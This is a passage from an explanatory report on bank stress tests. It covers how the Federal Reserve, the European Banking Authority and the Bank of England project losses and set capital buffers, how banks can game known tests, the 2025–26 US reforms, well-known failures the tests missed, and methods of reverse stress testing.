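A stress test estimates the loss in one scenario but not the probability of that scenario. For the three bets earlier in this report with the same clean record, it would give losses of 150, 99 and 50. Deciding which bets are worth making would still require an estimate of how often each loss occurs.

### Capital and the capital ratio

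A bank's capital is the value of its assets minus everything it owes. Losses reduce capital first, so depositors and other lenders are at risk only once it runs out.

Regulators compare capital with risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer assets count for less. A bank with $200 of government bonds, $600 of mortgages and $200 of business loans might count them at 0%, 50% and 100%, which gives $500 of risk-weighted assets. With $60 of capital, its capital ratio is 12%. The ratio used below counts only common equity as capital, which is mainly money invested by ordinary shareholders and profits the bank has kept.

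The ratio measures the losses a bank could absorb before its capital runs out, and a stress test estimates how much the bank would lose in a recession.

### From a recession to a capital requirement

After the financial crisis of 2007–09, Congress required the Federal Reserve to test large banks regularly. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) describes the steps.

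The staff first write a scenario with 28 variables. They choose a path for unemployment, then set the other variables to move roughly as they have in past recessions. The Federal Reserve (2026) applied its 2026 scenario to 32 banks. In that scenario, unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 percentage points to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%. Banks with large trading businesses also face a sudden market shock and the default of the trading partner that would cost them most. The staff count those losses in the scenario's first quarter because markets can collapse at any time.

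A set of 21 models then turns the scenario into losses and income for each bank. For most types of loan, the loss in a quarter is

probability of default × share of the loan lost after default × amount owed

In an ordinary quarter, a bank with $10 billion of mortgages might see 0.2% of borrowers default and lose 10% of what each of them owes, or $2 million in total. If rising unemployment in the scenario increases the default rate to 1%, and falling house prices increase the loss on each default to 40%, the bank loses $40 million. The total is 20 times as large because five times as many borrowers default and the bank loses four times as much on each.

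Banks give supervisors detailed data on their loans. If a bank's data are too poor to use, supervisors can assign a high loss rate, such as the 90th percentile among other banks, so the bank gains nothing by sending bad records.

Other models project interest, fees and running costs. The staff assume that the bank's balance sheet stays the same for all nine quarters of the test. This prevents a bank from passing by planning to "shrink to health", as the Federal Reserve puts it. A bank that stopped lending in a recession might save itself but make the recession worse.

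Adding the income and subtracting the losses gives a path for the capital ratio. Here is a simplified bank, ignoring taxes, with every amount per 100 of risk-weighted assets:

| Quarter | Losses so far | Income so far | Capital ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 12.0% |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 10.3% |
| 4 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 8.7% |
| 7 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 8.0% |
| 9 | 7.5 | 4.0 | 8.5% |

The lowest point matters more than the end, because a bank that runs out of capital in the seventh quarter may not be there for the recovery in the ninth. The Federal Reserve uses it to set the stress capital buffer, which is

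starting ratio − lowest ratio + four quarters of planned dividends

with a minimum of 2.5%. If this bank plans dividends worth 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets, its buffer is 12 − 8 + 0.5 = 4.5%. Adding the 4.5% minimum that applies to every bank gives a requirement of 9%. A bank that started with exactly 9%, lost 4 points and paid its dividends would have 4.5% left at the worst moment. The bank in the example has 12%, so it has 3 points to spare. If it fell below 9%, it would face limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses.

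The most systemically important banks also carry a surcharge. The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) shows how much the results vary:

| Bank | Minimum | Stress capital buffer | Surcharge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Express | 4.5% | 2.5% | none | 7.0% |
| Goldman Sachs | 4.5% | 3.4% | 3.5% | 11.4% |
| JPMorgan Chase | 4.5% | 2.5% | 4.5% | 11.5% |
| DB USA (part of Deutsche Bank) | 4.5% | 11.5% | none | 16.0% |

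Stress tests set the capital buffers of 31 banks, 12 of which have the minimum of 2.5%. A bank whose dividends and projected fall in capital ratio add up to only 1.5% can take on enough recession risk to deepen that fall by a percentage point without needing more capital.

The models also make a stress test partly dependent on history, which it is supposed to avoid. A scenario can be worse than anything on record, but the formulas that link unemployment to defaults come from past data, a limitation the Federal Reserve acknowledges. If a type of loan became popular only after the last crisis, its formula may have a peso problem, because the data would show little about how such loans perform in a crisis.

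### The European and British designs

In the European Union, banks run the calculations themselves, using their own models. The European Banking Authority (EBA) coordinates a test of the largest banks every two years. It publishes a scenario and a common set of rules, including that banks must assume their balance sheets stay unchanged. The European Central Bank and national supervisors challenge projections that look too optimistic. The test has no pass mark, but supervisors use the results when they decide how much extra capital to expect from each bank.

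This design draws on what banks know about their own customers, and an error in one bank's model doesn't affect the others. But a bank that projects smaller losses may get a lower capital requirement. In *Modeling Your Stress Away* (2018), Friederike Niepmann and Viktors Stebunovs compared the European tests of 2014 and 2016. They found that model changes reduced projected losses most at the banks whose losses would otherwise have risen most under the new scenario. Some of those changes may have been real improvements, but improvements alone would be unlikely to produce that pattern. The EBA has since moved some income projections from the banks to central models.

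The Bank of England combines the two approaches. The largest British banks submit projections, and the Bank's staff compare them with one another and with results from the Bank's own models before settling on a figure. They then check each bank's lowest projected capital ratio against a threshold called a hurdle rate. The Bank generally makes the scenario harsher when lending is booming and milder after a downturn, so that banks build up capital in good times. The Federal Reserve makes a smaller adjustment of this kind, in that it can assume a smaller rise in unemployment if the test takes place during a recession.

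The scenarios can differ in kind as well as severity. In the Bank of England's 2025 test, interest rates rose to 8% while house prices fell by 28%. The American scenario follows the usual pattern of post-war recessions, in which interest rates fall.

### How banks can game a known test

A bank that knows which date's balance sheet the supervisor will use can make itself look safer on that date. The bank with $60 of capital could sell $50 of business loans just before the test date and buy similar ones afterwards. Its risk-weighted assets would drop from $500 to $450 and its ratio would rise to 13.3%, while the loans it sold would add nothing to its projected losses. The assumption of an unchanged balance sheet makes this worse, because the staff would project the temporarily safer balance sheet forward for nine quarters.

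In *An Examination of Bank Behavior around Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, Cornett, Minnick and colleagues (2020) found that tested banks raised their capital ratios more than other banks did in the quarter when the test started, and that the difference reversed in later quarters. Window dressing would be expected to produce such a reversal, but tested banks are much larger than the rest, so other differences between the groups could contribute. The Federal Reserve has been choosing a different date for the market shock each year, between 1 October and 1 March, which makes it harder for banks to arrange their trading positions in advance.

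Banks can also use earlier results to predict later ones. In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (2016), Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala found that the losses projected for individual banks in 2013 were almost perfectly correlated with those projected in 2014. Some of this stability is reassuring, since a bank with risky loans one year probably still has them the next. But Glasserman and Tangirala also found high correlations between the scenarios of the 2014 test. They recommended more varied scenarios, because an extra one that ranks the banks in nearly the same order adds little information.

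The most serious kind of gaming exploits risks that the scenario leaves out. For example, suppose two investments each add 1 to a bank's yearly income. One loses 4 in a recession, while the other gains slightly in a recession but loses 10 if interest rates rise sharply. If the test's only scenario is a recession in which rates fall, it would raise the buffer for the first investment but not the second, giving the bank a reason to choose the more dangerous one. Basak and Shapiro's investor behaved similarly under a value-at-risk limit, leaving losses uninsured in the states that the limit didn't cover.

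Banks can also transfer risk to firms outside the stress tests, as they did when they bought crash insurance from Malachite and AIMCo. That made the banks safer only as long as the sellers could pay.

### Should the models be secret?

Until 2025 the Federal Reserve published descriptions of its models and lists of their main variables, but withheld many of the details. Supporters of secrecy compare publishing a model to giving students the exam questions in advance.

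Suppose a formula projects a loss of 3% on all office loans, but in a real recession one kind would lose 2% and another 6%. The riskier kind pays one percentage point more interest. A bank that can read the formula will see that moving $100 from the safer loans to the riskier ones earns an extra $1 a year and leaves its buffer unchanged, although it adds $4 to the loss in a recession. If many banks do this, a small error in the model leaves them all with the same large exposure. The Federal Reserve used to warn of a "model monoculture", in which banks copy its models and stop looking for risks the models miss.

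In its 2025 proposal, the Federal Reserve argued that publishing its full stress test models would let academics, analysts and banks find mistakes, help banks plan, and give investors a better view of each bank's risks. Stephen Miran, then a Fed governor, said the test had been "obscure since inception" and had not faced the scrutiny that disclosure brings, according to American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*.

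Even if secrecy prevents gaming, it may discourage banks from entering safe, useful businesses because they can't predict how the test will treat them. Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams showed in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023) that this harm can outweigh the benefit of secrecy, especially if the regulator can make up for gaming by setting a stricter passing standard. Glasserman and Tangirala's results also suggest that secrecy gave less protection than its supporters hoped.

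Banks have a strong reason to report a formula that exaggerates their losses and no reason to report one that understates them. If they write most of the comments, corrections will tend to lower the projected losses, even if every correction is right. Publishing the models works better if people with no stake in a lower capital requirement examine them just as closely.

### The lawsuit and the reforms of 2025–26

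Banks had complained for years that the models were opaque and that their capital requirements fluctuated from year to year. On 23 December 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that it would seek public comment on its models and scenarios, citing changes in administrative law. Later that month, bank groups including the American Bankers Association, the Bank Policy Institute and the Ohio Bankers League sued (ABA Banking Journal, *Fed advances proposal to add transparency to large bank stress tests*, 2025). They argued mainly that models and scenarios that determine capital requirements are rules, so the public has a right to comment on them first. Hintze (2026) credits the lawsuit with spurring the reforms. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, regretted that the Federal Reserve had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", in a statement quoted in FindKnowDo's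 *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

The Federal Reserve proposed averaging two years of results in April 2025, and published its models and a plan for yearly comment that October. In February 2026 it froze the existing buffers until 2027, so that it could correct the models before using them again. The 2026 test therefore changed no bank's requirement. According to Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, it also produced the smallest fall since 2020 in the banks' combined capital. Eight of the frozen buffers come from the 2024 test, so they reflect balance sheets from the end of 2023.

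*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the governors approved the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026. The rules largely follow the proposals. The public can now comment every year on the scenarios and on any important change to the models. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks instead of one, and the one that causes the bank the larger loss will count, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. That should make it harder to hide a position that loses money in only one kind of crash.

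The October proposal would also move the date of the balance sheets used in the test from 31 December to 30 September. The draft scenarios for the 2026 test came out on 24 October 2025, so banks had more than two months to adjust to them before 31 December. With the earlier date, a bank would have to adjust its balance sheet before seeing a scenario published in October, although it would already know the models.

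From 2028, the Federal Reserve will average each bank's two most recent results. If the results are x1, x2 and x3 in successive years, the average changes in the third year by

(x2 + x3)/2 − (x1 + x2)/2 = (x3 − x1)/2

If results vary independently around a stable level, this change is typically half as large as the change from x2 to x3. The Federal Reserve estimates that the reforms as a whole will cut year-to-year volatility by about 50%.

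Averaging also delays the response to a real increase in risk. If a bank's result jumps from 3% to 7%, its buffer rises only to 5% in the first year. On the other hand, a bank that makes its balance sheet look safer for a single test gets only half the benefit that year and the other half the next.

The Federal Reserve expects its proposed model changes to have no material effect on the total capital that banks must hold. But the changes would have raised the average capital ratio under stress by 0.29 percentage points had they applied in the previous two years, according to *DFAST model changes would boost capital ratios*. The staff made the changes before receiving any public comments, so they aren't evidence that comments from banks weaken the test.

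Michael Barr, who cast the only vote against the final rules, said that they would significantly weaken the test and the banks' resilience. He is also concerned, TNOnline reports, that the system would come to depend on a test that lacks credibility. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, wants to stop using the test to set capital requirements, according to 鲍, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. He wants supervisors to use it more flexibly, to look for weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Supervisors could then change the scenario without changing every bank's capital requirement, but they would have to persuade or order a bank to act on what they found.

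As of early October 2026, banks are still subject to the frozen buffers. The 2027 test will be the first to set new ones using models that the public could comment on.

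## What bank stress tests caught and what they missed

In February 2009, investors didn't know which large American banks could survive the recession. Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner announced a stress test of the 19 largest, which together held two-thirds of the banking system's assets. Supervisors usually keep their findings about individual banks secret, but this time they decided to publish them, hoping clear figures would calm the markets.

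The Federal Reserve published the results on 7 May 2009 in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*. It estimated that in a recession deeper than most forecasters expected, the 19 banks would lose about $600 billion over two years. They would lose 9.1% of their loans, a higher rate than American banks had suffered in the worst years of the 1930s.

To pass, a bank had to have common equity above 4% of its risk-weighted assets at the end of 2010, and a broader measure of capital above 6%. The banks as a group started with common equity of 5.3%. Nine had enough to pass. The other ten were short by $185 billion at the end of 2008, almost all of it common equity. By May, asset sales, share conversions and better profits than the scenario assumed had cut the shortfall to $74.6 billion, and the banks had until November to close it. Their common equity rose by more than $77 billion, according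 to the Dallas Fed (2009).

### How much the public money mattered

Alongside the test, the Treasury promised capital to any bank that could not raise enough privately. Frame, Gerardi and Willen, in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, call this promise critical to the test's perceived credibility. Without it, announcing that ten large banks were short of capital might have started the panic that supervisors were trying to prevent.

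The Treasury closed the programme in November 2009 without investing anything through it. Nine of the ten banks had filled their gaps, and the tenth, the car lender GMAC, got public money from another programme. Public support may have contributed to this result along with the published figures, because a guarantee can stop a panic without anyone using it, and the Treasury already owned $216 billion of preferred shares in the 19 banks. Citigroup accounted for most of the early reduction in the shortfall, largely by arranging to convert preferred shares into common ones. The Treasury owned up to $25 billion of those shares, so part of the new common equity was public money already invested in the bank, converted to a form that absorbs losses sooner.

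Investors also appear to have learned something from the results. *Backtesting European Stress Tests* (Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara, 2017) cites a study that found unusual movements in the share prices of banks with shortfalls. Nobody can measure how much of the recovery came from the information and how much from the money, because American banks received both at once. European governments soon published test results backed by a much weaker promise of money, and these reassured investors far less.

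### Five well-known misses

| Institution | Last reassuring result | Failure or rescue | Main reasons for the miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | 30 June 2008 | 6 September 2008 | Outdated model, mild scenario |
| Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland | 23 July 2010 | Ireland requested a rescue on 21 November 2010 | Loan losses set too low, loss of funding not modelled |
| Dexia | 15 July 2011 | October 2011 | Political limits on the scenario, loss of funding not modelled |
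| Banco Popular | 29 July 2016 | 6 June 2017 | Run on deposits not modelled |
| Silicon Valley Bank | None | 10 March 2023 | Bank not tested, wrong scenario, run on deposits not modelled |

### A model that nobody updated

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-sponsored companies that held or guaranteed $5.2 trillion of American mortgages in 2008. From 2002, their regulator required them to hold enough capital to survive ten years of heavy mortgage losses and large changes in interest rates. The economists Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag concluded that a company meeting this standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. Both companies exceeded the requirement in all 24 quarters it was in force. Then the government took them over and eventually put $187.5 billion into them.

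The regulator estimated its model of mortgage defaults from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. Frame and colleagues ran the published model on later loans, using the actual path of house prices and interest rates so that a wrong scenario couldn't explain its errors. For the end of 2007, the model predicted that about 0.5% of loans would default within two years, but about 2% did. In the early data, people who borrowed more than 90% of a house's value were about four times as likely to default as those who borrowed less than 60%. By the end of 2008, they were about 16 times as likely.

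Re-estimating the same model every quarter would have roughly halved its errors during the housing bust. Adding credit scores, local unemployment and whether borrowers had documented their income would have revealed a capital shortage a year earlier than the original model did.

The scenario was also too mild. House prices in it rose for the first ten quarters and later fell 11% from their peak, whereas the real fall was 18%. The improved model, given the real fall in prices, would have shown the shortage at the end of 2006. That result depends partly on hindsight, since researchers writing in 2015 knew which variables and what fall in prices to choose. The benefit of regular updating is more convincing, because a regulator could have done it without knowing what was coming.

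Even a perfect model would have given limited warning, because the test covered only loans the companies already had, and loans made in 2007 and 2008 caused most of the damage.

Frame and colleagues suggest that the regulator left the model unchanged partly because the law required it to publish every detail, which made changes cumbersome. The Federal Reserve's new rules on public comment could create a similar problem if its staff put off improvements to avoid the comment process.

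### A default that officials would not model

In July 2010, European supervisors published stress test results for 91 banks. Seven failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed, with projected capital ratios of 6.5% and 7.1% against a threshold of 6%. Within four months, large depositors and lenders were pulling money out of Irish banks, and the government had to ask for a rescue. In March 2011, the Irish central bank published the results of a much harsher test and required the same two banks to raise €18.5 billion.

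Neither the 2010 nor the 2011 European stress test scenario included a default by a European government, although Greece had needed a rescue in May 2010. Governments were insisting that no euro country would default, and an official scenario in which one did would have undermined that claim. On 21 July 2011, six days after the 2011 results were published, euro-area leaders agreed on a plan that imposed losses on private holders of Greek bonds.

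Dexia, a Belgian-French bank with large holdings of government bonds, passed the 2011 test with a projected ratio of 10.4% against a threshold of 5%. But it depended heavily on short-term borrowing, and by October it could no longer borrow enough. Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to break it up and guarantee up to €90 billion of its debt.

The 2011 test found 20 of 90 banks below the threshold, with a combined shortfall of €26.8 billion. That December, the European Banking Authority valued government bonds at market prices, raised the required ratio to 9%, and found a shortfall of €114.7 billion. The higher requirement explains part of the increase, so the earlier test's omission of a government default can't explain all of it.

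The 2011 test was still useful to investors, because it revealed how much each bank had lent to each government. Anyone who thought the scenario too optimistic could use those figures to estimate the losses from a Greek default.

### Runs on deposits

Stress tests estimate how much a bank would lose over two or three years, but a run can destroy it in days. Suppose a bank owns bonds that will repay $100, and has financed them with $92 of deposits and $8 of capital. Interest rates rise and the bonds' market price drops to $85. If depositors keep their money in the bank until the bonds mature, the bank receives the full $100 and can repay everyone. If they all withdraw now, it must sell the bonds for $85 and can't repay the full $92. Each depositor therefore has a reason to withdraw before the others do.

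Banco Popular, a Spanish bank with many bad property loans, had a projected capital ratio of about 7% in the 2016 European test, which had no pass mark. It reported a loss of about €3.5 billion for that year, and depositors, frightened by the property losses, withdrew money rapidly the following spring. The withdrawals left the bank so short of cash that the European Central Bank declared it failing or likely to fail on 6 June 2017. Santander bought it the next day for €1.

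The Federal Reserve had never stress-tested Silicon Valley Bank, which grew from $71 billion of assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. A 2018 law had relaxed the rules for banks of this size, and regulators then gave growing banks a long transition period, so its first test would have been in 2024.

An earlier test would probably have missed the danger anyway. In the main scenarios for 2022 and 2023, short-term interest rates stayed near zero or fell towards it, which would have raised the value of the bank's bonds. But the Federal Reserve raised rates from near zero to more than 4% during 2022. By the end of that year, the bonds the bank planned to hold to maturity were worth $15 billion less than their value in its accounts, a shortfall almost as large as its $16 billion of equity.

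Even a scenario with rising interest rates might not have been enough. Accounting rules let a bank ignore the losses that rising rates cause on its bonds as long as it doesn't sell them, and the Federal Reserve's models generally did the same. To see the danger, supervisors would have had to assume that depositors would leave and force a sale. On 9 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits, and they had asked for another $100 billion by the next morning, when regulators closed the bank.

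### Comparing projected losses with real ones

A list of failures can't show how accurate stress tests are in general. Their projections are hard to check directly because the scenarios almost never happen. Philippon and colleagues found an indirect way to check those from the 2014 European test, which covered 123 banks. Each bank had projected its losses under an ordinary forecast and under a recession for every country where it did substantial business. The difference between the two projections shows how sensitive the bank's losses are to the economy.

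Suppose a bank projected losses of 0.6% of its loans if the economy grew by 2%, and 1.0% if it shrank by 1%. Each extra point of growth lowers projected losses by about 0.13 percentage points. If the economy actually grew by 2.5%, the projected loss would be about 0.53%, which a researcher can compare with the actual loss in the bank's accounts. Philippon and colleagues used this method with growth, inflation and unemployment together.

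They found that the projections were accurate on average. The projections explained 43% of the variation in how far banks' losses departed from the ordinary forecast in 2014, and 21% in 2015. Large banks and government-owned banks hadn't underestimated their losses, but banks in countries with weak banking systems had, especially in Italy and to a lesser extent in Spain, even though the scenarios for those countries weren't unusually mild. These underestimates fit the evidence in *Modeling your stress away* that banks adjust their models in ways that reduce projected losses.

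The 2011 test did much worse than the 2014 test. Its ordinary forecast was too optimistic, and its recession projections added little information. Philippon and colleagues think the 2014 test was better because the European Central Bank checked the banks' work more closely and Europe had by then set up some common funds for rescuing banks. Supervisors can be more honest about a shortfall when there is money to fill it. This explanation is plausible and fits what happened in America in 2009, but a comparison of two tests can't confirm it, and the 2011 data were less detailed.

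We can learn little from these results about a real disaster, because predictions that are right on average in ordinary years can still be badly wrong in extreme ones. Growth in 2014 and 2015 was slightly better than the ordinary forecast, so the study could test the banks' sensitivity only in mild conditions. The predictions also missed the largest losses, and the study left out 32 banks with restructuring plans that had received state support after the 2008 crisis.

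American evidence is less encouraging, even for ordinary years. *Statistical Challenges of Stress Test Financial Stability Assessments* (Kupiec, 2020) found that the link between banks' performance and the economic variables in the scenarios was weak at best.

### When the losses are right and the capital is too low

A test can project losses well and still leave banks with too little capital. Acharya, Engle and Pierret (2013), in *Testing Macroprudential Stress Tests*, compared official tests in America and Europe with a method that uses only public market data. In simplified form, the method calculates a bank's shortfall in a severe market downturn as

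shortfall = k × [D + (1 − f) × E] − (1 − f) × E

Here D is what the bank owes, E is the market value of its shares, f is the fraction by which those shares would fall, and k is the required ratio of capital to total assets. A bank that owes $950 and has shares worth $50 would have $20 of equity left after a 60% fall in their value. If k is 5%, it would need $48.50, so it would be $28.50 short.

The two approaches gave similar estimates of losses, and both matched later losses well. But the official tests required much less capital, which proved inadequate. Acharya and colleagues blame risk weights, the system that counts safer assets for less. Suppose two banks each have $1,000 of assets:

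| | Bank with mostly government bonds | Bank with business loans |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | $800 of bonds, $200 of loans | $1,000 of loans |
| Risk-weighted assets | $200 | $1,000 |
| Capital | $24 | $80 |
| Official capital ratio | 12% | 8% |
| Capital as a share of all assets | 2.4% | 8% |

The first bank looks safer, but a 3% fall in the value of all its assets would wipe out its capital, while the second would still have $50 of capital. Dexia's high ratio in 2011 had the same weakness. The 2014 journal version of *Testing macroprudential stress tests* found that European banks with the best official ratios did no better than the rest when the debt crisis worsened in 2011. Risk weights also give banks a reason to accumulate assets that the rules count as safe.

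Estimates based on recent share prices can also make banks look safe just before a crisis, because prices fluctuate little in a long boom.

### Warnings in calm times

Central banks and the International Monetary Fund had run many tests of whole banking systems before 2008, and few if any had found serious weaknesses. In *Macro stress tests and crises* (2009), Alfaro and Drehmann looked for the reason by running simple stress tests on many past banking crises. Unless the economy was already weak, the great majority of scenarios based on earlier history were milder than what followed. Economic growth around many crises also didn't behave as the tests assume, and statistical relationships tended to break down.

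Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2012) concluded in *Stress-testing macro stress testing* that the tests were poorly suited to finding weaknesses in calm periods, though they could be effective in managing a crisis. The record in the table mostly supports this conclusion. In 2009 American banks were already known to be in trouble, and the test helped establish which ones and how badly. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac looked safe throughout the boom, when a warning would have been most useful.

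Supervisors have since responded to part of this criticism. The American scenario now raises unemployment to 10% even when the economy is healthy, so the test is no longer mild in good years. But a harsher recession scenario would have done little to reveal the weakness of Silicon Valley Bank, whose losses came from rising interest rates in a growing economy.

### Hedge funds that tested themselves

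Some hedge funds run stress tests voluntarily, so researchers can compare them with funds that don't. In *How do hedge funds manage portfolio risk?*, Cassar and Gerakos (2011) used reports that investors had commissioned on 427 funds between 2003 and 2007. About half of the funds used stress tests. For 114 funds, they also had monthly returns during the financial crisis.

In October 2008, funds that used stress tests lost an average of 3.7%, and funds that didn't lost 9.2%. The gap was about six percentage points after adjusting for size, investment style and other differences. The gap didn't appear in 2007 or early 2009, so the funds that used stress tests weren't simply better at investing. Having a full-time risk manager or limits on the size of positions made no detectable difference.

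Before the crisis, the investigators had also asked managers how their funds would perform in a one-month fall in share prices. Cassar and Gerakos compared the answers with the funds' returns from September to November 2008. Managers who used value at risk had more accurate expectations. Using stress tests was only slightly related to accuracy, and using scenario analysis was not related to it. The abstract of the published version, *Do Risk Management Practices Work?*, attributes more accurate expectations only to value at risk.

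These findings don't establish that value at risk is the better tool for rare disasters, because more than a third of the funds used all three methods and the data can't separate their effects well. Cautious managers may also be more likely to buy risk models, in which case the models didn't cause the smaller losses. Cassar and Gerakos acknowledge that funds without models may have been more likely to follow strategies similar to selling puts. The managers in their study ran the tests for their own use, whereas Structured Alpha's managers altered the results before showing them to investors.

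### Failures that never happened

The latest official results look reassuring. In the 2025 American test, 22 banks had hypothetical losses of about $550 billion, and their combined capital ratio fell from 13.4% to 11.6%. In 2026, 32 banks passed with a smaller fall. The 2025 European test projected losses of €547 billion across 64 banks, and their combined ratio fell by 3.7 percentage points to about 12%. There was no EU-wide test in 2026.

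A bank may do well in a stress test because it is strong or because the test is too easy, and its later survival doesn't show which. If a severe recession has a 4% chance of starting each year, a weak bank has a 66% chance of going ten years without one, and its clean record would then look the same as a strong bank's.

Even a severe shock may not test whether banks can withstand the losses assumed in a stress test. In April 2020, American unemployment reached 14.8%, well above the 10% in that year's main scenario. But the government replaced much of the income that people had lost, and lenders let many borrowers postpone payments, so defaults stayed low and banks avoided the losses that supervisors had expected high unemployment to cause.

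Successful tests are just as hard to recognise. Suppose five of 100 banks would fail in the next recession. A test identifies four of them, and supervisors make those four raise enough capital to survive. When the recession comes, only the fifth bank, which had passed the test, fails. Now suppose only one of the 100 banks would fail. The test misses it and flags four sound banks, and supervisors make those four raise capital they don't need. Again, the only bank to fail is one that had passed. An observer would see the same events in both cases, even though the test prevented four failures in the first and none in the second.

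None of the ten American banks found short of capital in the 2009 stress test failed afterwards. Some might have failed without the test, but they also had Treasury support, and the economy recovered. Comparing banks that barely passed a test with banks that barely failed it and had to raise capital could provide better evidence. The two groups would be similar beforehand, so a difference in how they fared in a later crisis would probably be due to the extra capital. This comparison would require a severe crisis and many banks near the passing threshold, but the latest American test included only 32 banks.

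## Reverse stress testing: starting from failure

A reverse stress test starts with a loss, such as one that would use up all of a bank's capital, and searches for the most plausible scenarios that would cause it. This reverses the order of an ordinary stress test, which starts with a scenario and calculates the loss.

Reverse stress testing guards against scenarios that leave out the event that could ruin the firm. The Federal Reserve's scenarios, for example, left out the rise in interest rates that helped to ruin Silicon Valley Bank. An analyst who asked what could wipe out the bank's equity would soon have had to consider a large fall in the value of its bonds, though perhaps not a run on its deposits. Pritsker (2017), in *Choosing Stress Scenarios for Systemic Risk Through Dimension Reduction*, makes the general point that regulators' tests ensure banks have enough capital for the chosen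 scenarios, but leave it unclear how banks would cope with other plausible ones.

### The likeliest way to lose a given amount

Many combinations of market moves can produce the same loss. *Stress Scenario Selection by Empirical Likelihood* (Glasserman, Kang and Kang, working paper 2013, journal article 2015) therefore defines the task as finding the most likely one. The calculation is simple for a linear portfolio, whose loss doubles when every market move doubles.

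Suppose a bank loses $2 million for each unit that share prices fall, and $1 million for each unit that credit spreads (the extra interest risky borrowers pay) rise. A unit is one standard deviation. Both moves follow bell curves with an average of zero, and their correlation is 0.5. The loss in millions is

a'x = 2x₁ + x₂

where x₁ is the fall in shares, x₂ is the rise in spreads and a = (2, 1). The covariance matrix S has 1s on its diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. How likely a scenario is depends only on its Mahalanobis distance from the average:

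D = √(x' S⁻¹ x)

This counts standard deviations while allowing for correlation, so two moves that usually happen together add less distance than two that don't. The likeliest scenario with loss L is the one with the smallest D. At that point, no small change that keeps the loss at L can reduce D, which requires x to be a multiple of Sa. Choosing the multiple that makes the loss equal L gives

x* = L × Sa / (a'Sa)

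In this example Sa = (2.5, 2) and a'Sa = 2 × 2.5 + 1 × 2 = 7. For a loss of $7 million, x* = (2.5, 2). Other routes to the same loss are much less plausible:

| Scenario | Fall in shares | Rise in spreads | Loss | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest combination | 2.5 | 2 | 7 | 2.6 |
| Shares alone | 3.5 | 0 | 7 | 4.0 |
| Spreads alone | 0 | 7 | 7 | 8.1 |

The scenario in which only shares fall is about 100 times less likely than the best combination. Yet scenario writers may well choose one dramatic move and leave everything else unchanged. *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2009) proves that the most plausible choice is to set the other factors at their expected values given that move. If shares fall by 3.5 units, spreads should rise by 1.75. That scenario has a distance of only 3.5 and costs $8.75 million, so it is both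 more plausible and more harmful than a fall in shares alone.

### Options, and loans that behave like them

The formula fails for a portfolio that contains options, because the loss is not proportional to the market's move. Suppose a fund has sold both puts and calls on a share index and loses roughly x² when the index moves by x standard deviations. It loses about 9 if the index rises or falls by 3 standard deviations. These two scenarios are equally likely but far apart, so a computer search that starts from a small rise and works outwards may never find the fall. With dozens of market factors, there may be many such separate regions to search.

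Breuer and colleagues approach the problem from the other side, by setting a maximum distance and finding the worst expected result within it. For a linear portfolio the two searches agree. They applied the method to model portfolios of €1 million in loans, some in euros and some in Swiss francs, to borrowers who would repay from income in euros. Each portfolio had an expected profit of about €16,000. They compared a hand-picked scenario, a 3% fall in GDP, with the worst scenario at the same distance of 5.42:

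| Loans | Expected result if GDP falls 3% | Worst equally plausible result |
|---|---|---|
| Euros, stronger borrowers | €15,811 | €15,626 |
| Euros, weaker borrowers | €14,249 | €13,291 |
| Francs, stronger borrowers | €15,870 | −€95,591 |
| Francs, weaker borrowers | €15,950 | −€98,101 |

In the GDP scenario, the weaker borrowers look safer with franc loans than with euro loans. But if the franc rises sharply, they owe far more in euros and many default, causing losses greater than the €80,000 of capital regulators would require for these loans. The lender has in effect sold an option on the franc, earning a steady margin until the franc rises too far.

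The worst scenario can also switch direction as the search widens. For the financially stronger franc borrowers, the worst case within a distance of 4 is a weaker franc, which slightly reduces the value of the lender's margin and leaves a profit of €13,859. Within a distance of 6, the worst case is a much stronger franc and a loss of €135,203. A lender who stopped at 4 would buy protection against a weaker franc and miss the larger risk from a stronger one.

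Breuer and colleagues calculate how much of the worst loss each factor would cause by itself. The exchange rate alone accounts for 65% to 100% of the worst losses on franc loans, so the lender knows what to hedge. For euro loans to weaker borrowers, GDP alone accounts for 62% of the worst loss within a distance of 6, and interest rates alone for 10%. The remaining 28% arises only when both move together, so testing one factor at a time would miss it.

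### Past losses instead of a bell curve

Real markets have more extreme moves than a bell curve predicts. Glasserman and colleagues therefore work from the data. They keep only the past periods in which the portfolio lost at least L, and average the market moves in those periods. This average overshoots the likeliest scenario, because some of the losses were much larger than L. They correct it by multiplying by

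(ν − 1) / ν

where a lower ν means a heavier tail. Market data often have a ν of 5 to 7, so the multiplier is about 0.80 to 0.86. To show the uncertainty, they also give some bad periods more weight than others, within limits, and map the range of averages that results.

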